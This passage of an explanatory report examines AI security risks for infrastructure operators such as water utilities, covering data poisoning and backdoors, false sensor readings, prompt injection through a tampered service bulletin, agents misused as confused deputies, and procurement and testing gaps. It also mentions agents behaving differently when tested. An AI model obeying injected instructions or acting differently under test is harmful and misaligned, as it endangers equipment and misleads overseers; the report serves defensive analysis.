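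| Entry point | Before the assistant | What an attacker could influence afterwards | Possible physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Repair records served planning and accounting | Which warning signs the predictive model learns | The model rates a failing pump as healthy, and the pump breaks down |
| Model files | None | Every score or answer from the altered model | Crews service the wrong pumps across the whole network |
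| Retrieved documents | A false manual could mislead whoever read it | The text that the LLM reads, including hidden instructions | A technician leaves out a step and damages a pump |
| Tools | Employees wrote all work orders | Which work orders the assistant drafts or sends | A crew takes a healthy pump out of service while a faulty one keeps running |
| Credentials | Accounts of employees and suppliers | Everything the assistant's account can read or change | None if the account can only read; stopped pumps if it reaches the controllers |
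| Supplier's cloud | A remote connection for servicing | The readings that leave the utility and the advice that comes back | Warnings arrive late or not at all |
| Update channel | Updates for controllers and office software | The next version of the model | An assistant that passed its tests starts giving bad advice |

Stolen credentials are the most direct route to the equipment, because an attacker who takes over an account with access to the pump controllers can control them without getting anyone to act on false advice.

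A utility can add some of these entry points unintentionally. According to CISA, some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, so replacing an old controller with one could create a path from the internet to a pump.

Attackers can also steal data to plan a later attack. Training a model usually means collecting operating data in one place, and CISA warns that a thief could use that data to damage equipment more precisely. Network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and flow readings normally lose their usefulness sooner, but a model trained on them may preserve their patterns. Someone who stole a water utility's demand model might learn when the tanks are usually at their lowest.

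### Poisoned training data

The assistant's predictive model learns from past readings and repair records, so anyone who can edit those records can influence its predictions. Because failures are rare, a few edits can be enough to distort what it learns. If the utility has 20,000 records and only 40 of them show failures, an attacker can hide half of the failures by relabeling 20 records, or 0.1% of the total, as normal. The effect resembles bias from incomplete records, except that the attacker chooses which pumps the model will overlook.

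A backdoor is hard to find because it makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

LLMs learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many documents an attacker would have to plant there to poison a model. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model tested, which learned from 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

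The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document was an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250, although those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text did not protect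 them.

The result also held for fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This is closer to what a utility or its supplier might do with its own documents. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its general abilities hardly changed.

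These results do not prove that an attacker could plant a working backdoor in a model that a utility would buy. The largest model in the study is small by commercial standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour that users would notice. Training an agent to send a wrong command in one particular situation might take more documents. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a product, and earlier findings are inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

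Souly and colleagues add that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Even so, the study undermines the assumption that a huge amount of training text dilutes a few bad documents until they are harmless.

### False readings that agree with each other

An attacker can also feed the model false readings without changing the model itself. Operators have long guarded against faulty sensors by checking readings against each other. If 1,000 cubic metres flow into a tank in an hour and 800 flow out, the tank must gain 200. If an attacker changes the outflow reading to 900, the figures no longer add up, and the software can raise an alarm. But if the attacker also changes the recorded gain to 100, the figures add up again and this check misses the change.

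Power grids run this kind of check on a much larger scale. Software called a state estimator combines meter readings with a model of the network to estimate the condition of the whole grid. It then compares the readings with the values the estimate implies, and large differences indicate bad readings. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows that an attacker who knows the network can coordinate false readings so that they fit together as well as true ones. The estimate is then wrong, but the differences stay small, so the check doesn't detect the false readings.

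In an expanded version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated the attack on standard test networks. The largest had 1,122 meters, and an attacker usually had to control only ten of them to give one estimated quantity a chosen false value.

The conditions for this attack are hard to meet. The attacker has to falsify readings from protected places such as substations and know the grid's current layout, which changes with every repair or breakdown and is normally known only to the control centre. The simulations used a simplified model of power flow that is less accurate for large grids, though Liu and colleagues mention that other researchers later devised an attack for a more realistic model that required less knowledge of the system. Liu and colleagues also point out that experienced control-room staff may notice that something is wrong.

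AI could reduce two of these obstacles. A central collection of training data may contain the layout the attacker needs. If a predictive model acts directly on the estimate, there may also be no experienced employee to become suspicious.

A machine-learning monitor could add a second check. It learns patterns that the physical equations don't contain, such as how demand normally falls after midnight, so it might flag readings that satisfy the equations. But an attacker can try to deceive the monitor too. ASD's ACSC warns that adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a model, can cause wrong classifications where security depends on correct ones. A monitor that keeps learning from live data might also learn to treat false readings as normal if they start small and grow slowly.

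A source that the attacker doesn't control is a more reliable check on AI output than another model that uses the same readings. CISA suggests training staff to compare the output with other sensors and their own senses. If the screen shows a pump running but the technician next to it hears nothing, the utility has found a problem.

### Why an LLM cannot reliably separate instructions from data

An attacker may only need to write something that the assistant's LLM will read in order to influence it. Suppose attackers alter a service bulletin on a pump manufacturer's website, adding a line hidden from human readers that tells AI systems to treat the yearly bearing inspection as complete. When a technician asks which pumps are due for inspection, the assistant retrieves the bulletin, follows the hidden instruction and leaves the pump off its list. A few months later the bearing fails, and the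 attackers have stopped the pump without entering the utility's network.

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, a weakness in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database carries it out. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), NCSC technical director David C explains why this remedy doesn't work for LLMs.

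Before the LLM answers the technician, a program joins the supplier's instructions, the technician's question and the bulletin into one sequence of tokens. The LLM calculates the next token from the whole sequence, and nothing in that calculation restricts which tokens can act as instructions. Developers can add a label before the bulletin saying that it is only data, but the label is also made of tokens. It makes the model less likely to follow the hidden line, but the model still might.

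Other countermeasures have the same limit. Developers can train a model to follow its user's instructions over any in a document, which makes this behavior more likely but does not guarantee it. They can also filter out suspicious text, but a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will miss the many other ways to say the same thing.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this separation and applied it to various LLMs, none of which scored high. Better-worded prompts and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. The scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested, but developers still build LLMs that predict the next token from a single sequence.

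Some researchers are trying to change the model itself. An LLM turns each token into a list of numbers (an embedding), and normally uses the same embedding whether the token comes from an instruction or from a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data, so that the model receives the word "stop" in a different form when it comes from a document. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating the first stage of training. It improved scores for separating instructions from data, even without special safety training. The approach is promising because it addresses the cause, but the model still has to learn to treat the two forms differently, and a better score doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail.

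Even a good defence can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If it blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. David C advises logging what the LLM reads, writes and does with its tools, because a series of failed tool requests may reveal an attacker who is still refining the attack.

SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins, and by then many websites depended on vulnerable databases. David C fears that companies are now repeating this pattern with LLMs, and thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. An LLM may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

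### How an attacker borrows an agent's access

Prompt injection is more dangerous when the LLM is part of an agent with access to important systems. In a fictional scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation uses a procurement agent to approve purchases and communicate with vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

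An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. These actions come from a trusted account, so they trigger no alert. They also look legitimate in the logs, which delays discovery.

Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them. The damage in the scenario is financial, but at a waterworks it could become physical. If the attacker cancelled an order for spare pump motors, the utility might find out only when a motor failed and there was no spare to replace it.

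Checking the agent's permissions at every request would not have been enough, because an agent that is allowed to approve any payment passes every check. The organisation also trusted the minor tool too easily. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and ASD's ACSC notes that they choose persuasively described tools more often. An attacker can therefore publish a harmful tool with a persuasive description, or with a name that resembles a legitimate tool's.

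Developers can usually fix a confused deputy vulnerability in conventional software. But David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the LLM can use.

### What attackers have done so far

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to include a confirmed case of an attacker harming infrastructure through the operator's own AI. In the closest cases, attackers used AI themselves or broke into conventional equipment.

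Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attacker used Claude and GPT models to help plan and carry out the campaign. After compromising the utility's office network, the attacker tried to attack its operational technology (OT). Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, based on more than 350 files and other traces of the attack, concludes that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial equipment. Dragos sells industrial security, so it has little reason to play down the threat. Its report also concludes that the models make industrial equipment easier to find for intruders who are already in the office network.

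In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems, according to CISA figures in SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. The targets were typically controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that more than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota and nine were in Michigan. In Braham, Minnesota, the attack shut down the city's well and treatment plant until staff restored them. Most of the utilities kept operating manually, and officials said the water remained safe.

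The lack of confirmed attacks on operators' AI is only weak evidence that the danger is small. ASD's ACSC acknowledges that information about threats to agents is incomplete and may miss kinds of attack unique to them. Investigators could also take a successful attack for a model error or an employee's mistake, because the logs would show a trusted account at work. Few operators seem to have put agents near physical equipment yet. Attackers also have little reason to try anything more complicated while they can reach a pump controller through an unprotected modem.

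### What the defences can and cannot stop

Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls what passes between them. One-way data flow is a strict form of segmentation, and CISA prefers designs in which the OT network sends data out and the AI system has no permanent access to it. At the utility, the historian could send a copy of the pump readings to a server in the business network every five minutes, and the assistant would use only this copy. Even an attacker who fully controlled the assistant could not use the link to reach a pump.

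A one-way link is the best protection against direct physical harm because it works whatever the model outputs. However, the assistant can't adjust any equipment, and its data may be five minutes old. That delay hardly matters for predicting next month's failures, but it rules out tasks that need a response within seconds. The link also doesn't stop false readings from reaching the assistant or false advice from reaching a technician, and a forgotten modem on a pump controller would bypass it completely. CISA therefore suggests asking suppliers whether their AI can run on the operator's premises without a constant connection, and giving the operator control over switching it off.

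Least privilege limits the damage an attacker can do through the connections that remain. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the assistant reads a manufacturer's bulletin, it should be able to do only what the manufacturer could, so it may summarise the bulletin but not send a work order.

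The rule is sound but inconvenient, since much of an assistant's value comes from combining outside documents with internal tools. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant draft the work order and have a planner send it. The planner should check the order against the pump's maintenance schedule rather than rely on the assistant's explanation, which may repeat what the attacker wrote.

Utilities can protect model files and updates by checking their origin. A software bill of materials lists a product's components, and a cryptographic signature lets the utility confirm that a file is the one its supplier released. Neither can detect poisoned training data, so a supplier will unknowingly sign a model that has learned from 250 planted documents. An attacker who controls the supplier's systems may also be able to sign a harmful update, and could then reach many operators at once.

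The utility has more control over the data it produces itself. It can log who changes a repair record and when, and compare a sample of the records with invoices for replacement parts. If an invoice shows a new motor for a pump with no recorded failure, the utility should find out why. This comparison would catch deliberately relabelled failures as well as honest mistakes.

Monitoring can catch some of what gets past the other defences. CISA describes a predictive maintenance system that can read operational technology data but not change anything. A statistical check flags unusual predictions, a log keeps all inputs and outputs, and testers regularly try to attack the system. The check would probably flag it if the system suddenly predicted no failures, but would probably miss a backdoor that hides failures in a single pump.

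A small utility cannot do all of this at once. After the attacks of July 2026, it should first find and close any direct connection between a controller and the internet, because attackers are using these connections now. Next, it should place any AI behind a one-way link and remove any access the AI doesn't need. Defences against poisoning matter more for large operators that train their own models, since a small utility can do little about a supplier's training data.

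### AI on the defenders' side

Operators also use AI to defend themselves, which may offset some of the added risk. CISA lists uses such as detecting threats in combined OT and office data, choosing protective measures, and defending networks autonomously. Few small utilities can pay someone to read security logs overnight, but a model can process them. Software may also detect problems that staff can't see. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that, by July, attackers were disabling safety shutdowns on controllers while the displays looked normal. A monitor that compared the displays with independent measurements might have detected this.

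A detector's usefulness depends heavily on its false-alarm rate, because attacks are rare. Suppose the utility's systems record 100,000 events a day, one of which belongs to an attack. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Staff who have to investigate them all may well dismiss the real one. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would mean about ten false alarms a day, which a small team could manage. CISA therefore asks operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real events they expect.

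An AI model used for defense is itself a new entry point for attackers. An LLM that checks logs and emails for signs of an attack is inherently exposed to prompt injection, because it has to read text that attackers have written. If the system could also disconnect a pumping station on its own, an attacker might be able to shut the station down just by imitating an attack.

Attackers are also gaining from AI. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) presents AI as worsening weaknesses that specialists have warned about for years. According to Calderone, five US agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI to generate working attack scripts for a common type of Siemens controller, which greatly reduces the skill and time they need. The OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) classes these attacks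 as an incident in which AI has already led to harm or disruption. However, an AI wrote the entry's summary, so the entry adds little independent confirmation.

None of this evidence measures the net effect. To measure it, researchers would have to compare similar utilities with and without defensive AI over the same period and count the attacks each group stopped and missed. The July attacks show that exposed controllers are dangerous, but not how much AI contributed or whether a defensive model would have prevented them.

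Attackers will use AI whether or not a utility does, which is a good reason for the utility to consider AI for defence. A monitoring system can do most of the defensive work from a one-way copy of the data and leave the response to staff, so it adds little risk to the pumps. An assistant that needs a permanent connection into the OT network is harder to justify, because its savings have to outweigh the risk of giving attackers a new route to the equipment.

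## Why the risks are hard to see at purchase and deployment

An operator can weigh the savings from an AI product against its risks only if it knows what the product contains and how it fails. When the operator signs the contract, the supplier has most of this information. The operator later gains experience with the product, but that experience can make the product look safer than it is.

### What suppliers know and buyers do not

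Suppose the imaginary water utility needs to replace a pump controller. The purchasing department compares prices, delivery times and compatibility with the existing network. One of the controllers contains a predictive model that adjusts the pump's speed, a feature the brochure calls "adaptive optimisation". If the utility picks that one, it buys AI without anyone having decided to, and nobody starts the review that a purchase recognised as AI would get.

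Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, considers this one of the weakest points in managing AI, because AI increasingly comes built into purchased products. He draws on reports from security chiefs in five sectors, including energy and health. His group used AI tools to find common themes in the reports, so his list is a set of shared complaints rather than a measurement.

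*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews in Australia with 32 executives and managers from 27 energy, water and communications operators, held between December 2025 and April 2026. One participant said that mentions of AI in upgrades may be "embedded in small text". Others described suppliers switching on AI features in software that the operator had approved without those features.

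The supplier knows, or can find out, which data trained the model, which tests went badly before release and what has gone wrong for other customers, while the utility gets a brochure and a demonstration. The utility knows some things the supplier doesn't, such as how much sand its pumps have to handle, but it can't tell whether the sand will affect the model's performance without knowing which pumps the training data came from. CISA warns that a lack of openness can also hide functions that connect to outside systems or change standard engineering procedures.

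A published score doesn't remove this disadvantage. In the earlier pump example, the advertised score was 84%, but the detection rate on the buyer's own pumps was 30%. A vendor that has the separate results has little commercial reason to disclose the bad one. Offers are also hard to compare because suppliers, agencies and sectors classify the same system differently, according to Clinton.

Some of the confusion arises within the buyer's own organisation. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre behind the workshop report by Crichton and colleagues, found that it can be unclear who in a company is responsible for AI risk. One participant called it a "hot potato" that executives pass around. At the utility, the purchasing department might check the price, the IT department the network connection, and the engineers whether the pump runs. All three could approve the controller without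 anyone checking what it does in a heatwave.

### A business case that omits the missed failure

CISA's guidance includes a fictional business case in which an organisation wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of how productively equipment runs. The only risk the business case lists is that wrong predictions could lead to premature replacement of equipment. It omits the risk that the generator fails without warning, which the system is supposed to prevent.

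The targets would not reveal such failures either. Suppose a plant has ten generator failures a year and each stops production for 20 hours, or 200 hours in total. With a warning, staff can plan the repair and stop production for only five hours. If the model predicts only four of the ten failures, downtime still falls to 4 × 5 + 6 × 20 = 140 hours, a 30% cut that beats the project's target.

Maintenance costs can be even more misleading. If managers trust the model and stop routine overhauls, costs fall immediately, whether or not the model works. Worn parts may take years to fail, long after managers have declared the project a success.

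CISA's example does also require "reliable predictive failure detection", but without a number. Elsewhere, the guidance tells operators to estimate how many false alarms and missed events to expect, and to ask first whether an established method would do the job. The case is invented, so it isn't evidence of how real operators write theirs. But security agencies from seven countries left missed failures off the list of risks, and a busy maintenance department could make the same omission.

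Savings appear in the accounts every month, but the risk of a rare accident does not show up there until the accident happens. Suppose an AI system saves a utility €50,000 a year but adds a 1% yearly chance of an accident that costs €10 million. The expected loss is €100,000 a year, twice the saving. Yet the chance of ten years without an accident is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the utility would most likely save €500,000 over that time and lose nothing. A business case should therefore state how many failures the model may miss and what the worst of them would cost.

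### Why a clean trial cannot rule out rare failures

A 90-day trial without a dangerous failure is weak evidence that a new controller is safe, though the utility may take it as proof. The 3/n rule for error-free answers also applies to hours of operation. Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so at 95% confidence the trial can't rule out a rate of about one dangerous failure every 720 hours, or 30 days.

Suppose dangerous failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

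e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n, or about 3/n

Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the bound is 3 / 2,160, or about 0.0014 failures an hour, which is about 12 a year. The utility would need about 30 years without a failure to show with the same confidence that the controller fails less than once in ten years.

The bound is not an estimate. A controller that passes the trial probably fails much less than 12 times a year, but the trial can't tell a fairly bad controller from a very good one:

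| True rate of dangerous failures | Chance of a clean 90-day trial |
|---|---|
| 12 a year | 5% |
| 4 a year | 37% |
| 1 a year | 78% |
| 1 in ten years | 98% |

A controller that fails every year would disappoint any water utility, yet it passes nearly four times in five.

The calculation also favours the supplier by assuming that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, that the trial resembles normal use, that staff notice every failure and that nobody changes the system. A trial from March to May includes neither a heatwave nor a hard frost, so its result is little evidence of how the system would perform in either. If the controller wrongly lets a pump wear out faster, nobody will see a failure within 90 days.

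Running the trial at 30 pumping stations for one year would yield 30 station-years, which would help to find faults that strike stations separately, such as a loose cable. It would be a poor way to find faults in the model, because all 30 stations run the same model and have the same weather. If the year were mild, the model would go untested in harsh weather at every station.

The same arithmetic applies to conventional controllers, but engineers can read a conventional controller's rules and work out what it will do at any pressure, including pressures that never occurred in the trial. This is much harder with a learned model, so the buyer depends more on the trial.

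Tests away from the live plant can help. CISA recommends starting on equipment set up for testing, then moving to more realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then to the plant itself. Virtual controllers can speed up testing where physical effects don't matter, so the utility could replay its worst ten days on record in an afternoon. But the tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include, and the rare failure may be one nobody has imagined. A trial is still worth running, because it exposes frequent faults cheaply and a failed trial is strong evidence against a product.

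### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented gap between a supplier's figures and a buyer's results comes from hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record systems, supplied a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which quick treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was published. The study tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

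Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* covers what researchers described as the first independent test of the model. They used the same kind of ranking score as the bearing tests, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing. The model scored 63% at Michigan Medicine, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's documents and other data it had reported with health systems.

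At the hospital's alarm setting, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model caught roughly 840 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%) and missed about 1,700. It also raised false alarms in about 6,100 hospital stays without sepsis, so only 12% of its alarms were correct.

When the model raised no alarm in the same test, the patient did not have sepsis in 95% of cases, a figure that would have looked good to a buyer. But 93% of all stays were free of sepsis, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been right almost as often.

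Epic's number and the researchers' number could both be correct. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In his view, Epic relied on billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to hospitals or patients. This is the wrong-label problem again, and a buyer who saw only Epic's number would have had no reason to ask what it measured.

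The model's performance also depended on the hospital. In independent tests, the first version scored between 47%, which is worse than guessing, and 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Good warnings would have been especially valuable at these centres.

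Epic has since replaced the model with a second version, released in November 2022, which learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In a later test at four large US health systems, covering 227,091 hospital stays, the new version scored between 82% and 92%. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which reports that test, still found large differences between institutions and many false alarms, and advises hospitals to test the model locally. The improvement is probably real, but it may be larger or smaller than the scores suggest because the tests of the two versions used different hospitals.

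The old figures are not a fair measure of today's product, but it is still instructive that hundreds of hospitals installed the model before anyone independent had published a test of it. Hospitals were in a good position to discover the problem, because they eventually learn which patients had sepsis and have thousands of cases to count. A water utility with five pump failures a year could use an equally weak model for a decade and still have too few cases to prove that it was weak.

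### What installation hides

Some AI agents behave differently when tested, and even a thorough test describes only one version of a product. Participants told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that suppliers "change the model whenever they want" and that customers can't see which model is running. If the supplier of the utility's controller replaces the model every three months, each version runs for only about 90 days. After five years without a failure, the utility's evidence about the current version still supports only an upper bound of 12 failures a year. To count the earlier years, the utility must assume that the new model resembles the old ones, and only the supplier knows whether it does.

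Experienced staff can also hide a model's faults by correcting its output. Suppose the utility's demand model forecasts 10% too little on hot days, and a shift leader raises the forecast by hand. The tanks stay full, and the managers extend the contract because the system seems to work well. They discover the error only when she retires or takes a summer holiday.

Her corrections can also hide the model's errors from the drift monitor, which records almost no error if it compares actual demand with her corrected forecast. The utility can avoid this by storing the model's original output, along with each correction and a short reason for it. This costs very little, but it requires managers to treat corrections as useful information, since staff who expect trouble for departing from the forecast will not report their corrections.

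Model drift is similarly easy to overlook. Anna Corsaro, in HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, argues that a model outside its familiar range keeps producing plausible outputs, so no conventional alarm sounds. She also describes how a tool that starts by giving advice can end up making the decisions in practice without anyone having approved the change. Her article is an opinion piece without data, but the first point follows from how alarms work. A low-pressure alarm sounds when a reading falls below a limit, so a demand forecast that is 10% too low won't trigger it until the tanks run down.

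Ordinary logs don't solve the problem, because they mostly record that a command came from a valid account and that the equipment carried it out. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare incident in its own records. CISA advises operators to log an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of employees and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator may not learn that a model was involved. Clinton doubts that this is enough, since nobody can yet reliably reconstruct what information an AI system had and how it was configured when it made a past decision.

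### AI that nobody approved

The controls described so far assume that the operator knows it is using AI. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues asked the 27 operators in their study about shadow AI, which is staff use of unapproved AI tools. Only one operator reported none, and it had blocked unapproved tools early on. Some participants at the others estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of staff used them.

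Most of this use was routine, with employees asking chatbots to draft reports, summarise regulations or help with code. But some uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public AI services. At one operator, software that detects sensitive data leaving the organisation raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Administrators with extensive access rights also used chatbots, and some could install any software they wanted.

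The participants reported no major incident, no unapproved agents and no unapproved AI in safety-critical tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because they were senior people who may not know what happens on a night shift, and the 27 operators were not a statistical sample. Several participants judged the danger mainly by whether customer data had leaked. This is the wrong test for infrastructure, because a network diagram contains no personal data but is still very useful to an attacker.

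False information can also enter the utility this way. One participant said that staff used unapproved tools to produce training materials. If an LLM adds an invented step to a guide for new employees, they will learn it as the utility's own rule, and anyone investigating a later accident will find no record of where the step came from.

Banning the tools has limited effect because employees can photograph a screen with their own phones, and the operator can then no longer see the practice at all. Many of the operators instead offered an approved chatbot. Participants thought this reduced unapproved use but did not end it, especially where the approved tool was less capable. Slow budgets add to the problem, and one participant pointed out that an employee can open a free account in a minute while an organisation with a five-year planning cycle can't respond quickly to a new technology.

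Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that operators often justified their tolerance by the lack of visible harm. This is the same reasoning as relying on a clean 90-day trial, but it is weaker because nobody is counting the failures.

### What government assessments left out

Operators might hope to rely on government assessments of these risks. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required the federal agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess its AI risks within 90 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then checked whether the assessments followed six basic steps of risk assessment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers all 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for a subsector.

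| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Describing the method | 15 |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 |
| Identifying potential risks, including their likelihood | 0 |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 |
| Identifying countermeasures | 16 |
| Matching countermeasures to risks | 0 |

The agencies could list uses of AI and possible ways to reduce the danger, but they could not say how large the danger was. Only one assessment covered the likelihood of a harmful event. None combined likelihood with severity, so the agencies could not say which risk deserved money first. One assessment listed countermeasures against attackers who use AI but did not connect them to particular risks.

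The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the lack of data about a fast-changing technology. DHS was also at fault for leaving likelihood out of its template. GAO's criticism is fair, though likelihood was also the hardest figure to supply. An agency can't estimate the likelihood of a rare AI failure from past accidents if there have been hardly any, for the same reason that a utility can't estimate it from a trial. The agencies could still have given a range and stated how little evidence supported it.

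A revised template released in August 2024 closed some gaps but still did not fully address likelihood. DHS agreed to fix this, with a target date of 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the government later paused a related memorandum on infrastructure security while it reviewed its policy. GAO still lists its recommendation as open. As of February 2026, DHS expected to complete the work by 31 March 2027, two years after its original target.

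### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI as a product. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The supplier of such a system will have to manage its risks throughout its life and check the training data for gaps and likely bias. It must also document the system, build in automatic logging, make sure people can oversee the system, and tell the operator how accurate it is and what its limits are. Operators will have to follow the instructions, assign competent staff to supervise the system, and keep its logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these infrastructure systems. For AI in products covered by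 separate EU safety laws, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

The duty to disclose accuracy and limits addresses the supplier's information advantage, and would give the buyer in the pump example a right to better figures than a single average. But the Act has gaps. A safety component protects people or equipment, so a model that schedules pumps to save electricity may fall outside the definition even though its mistakes could empty the tanks. Suppliers of infrastructure systems check their own compliance, without outside review. Systems already in use before the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A European utility that buys a controller in 2026 or 2027 therefore has to secure most of this protection through its contract.

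### What buyers can do, and what it costs

A software bill of materials is the remedy that takes an operator the least work, because the supplier produces it. It can show that a controller contains an AI model, and CISA advises buyers to also ask where the supplier hosts its models. But the minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, so the list need not include the training data or the conditions under which the model performs badly. The G7 countries' cybersecurity group has discussed extra entries for AI.

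CISA suggests that contracts should require suppliers to tell customers when they discover that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to the usual warnings about security holes. This may be the most valuable term, because only the supplier hears from every customer. A utility should also ask for notice before any change of model and for the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. These terms only help if the supplier looks for faults and customers report them. If shift leaders at every utility correct a low forecast by adding 10% and don't report it, the supplier has nothing to disclose. Compensation after an accident also doesn't restore the water supply.

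Local validation can double as an acceptance test. If the utility has records of 40 pump failures and the model detects 36 of them, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 97%. That is enough to reject a model that detects only 30% of failures, but not to distinguish a good model from an excellent one. Before the test, the utility should set the pass mark and the level of performance at which it will later switch back to conventional automation, as CISA recommends. It should repeat the test after every significant update.

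Incident reporting could spread knowledge that no single operator can collect. CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, will require operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*). The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

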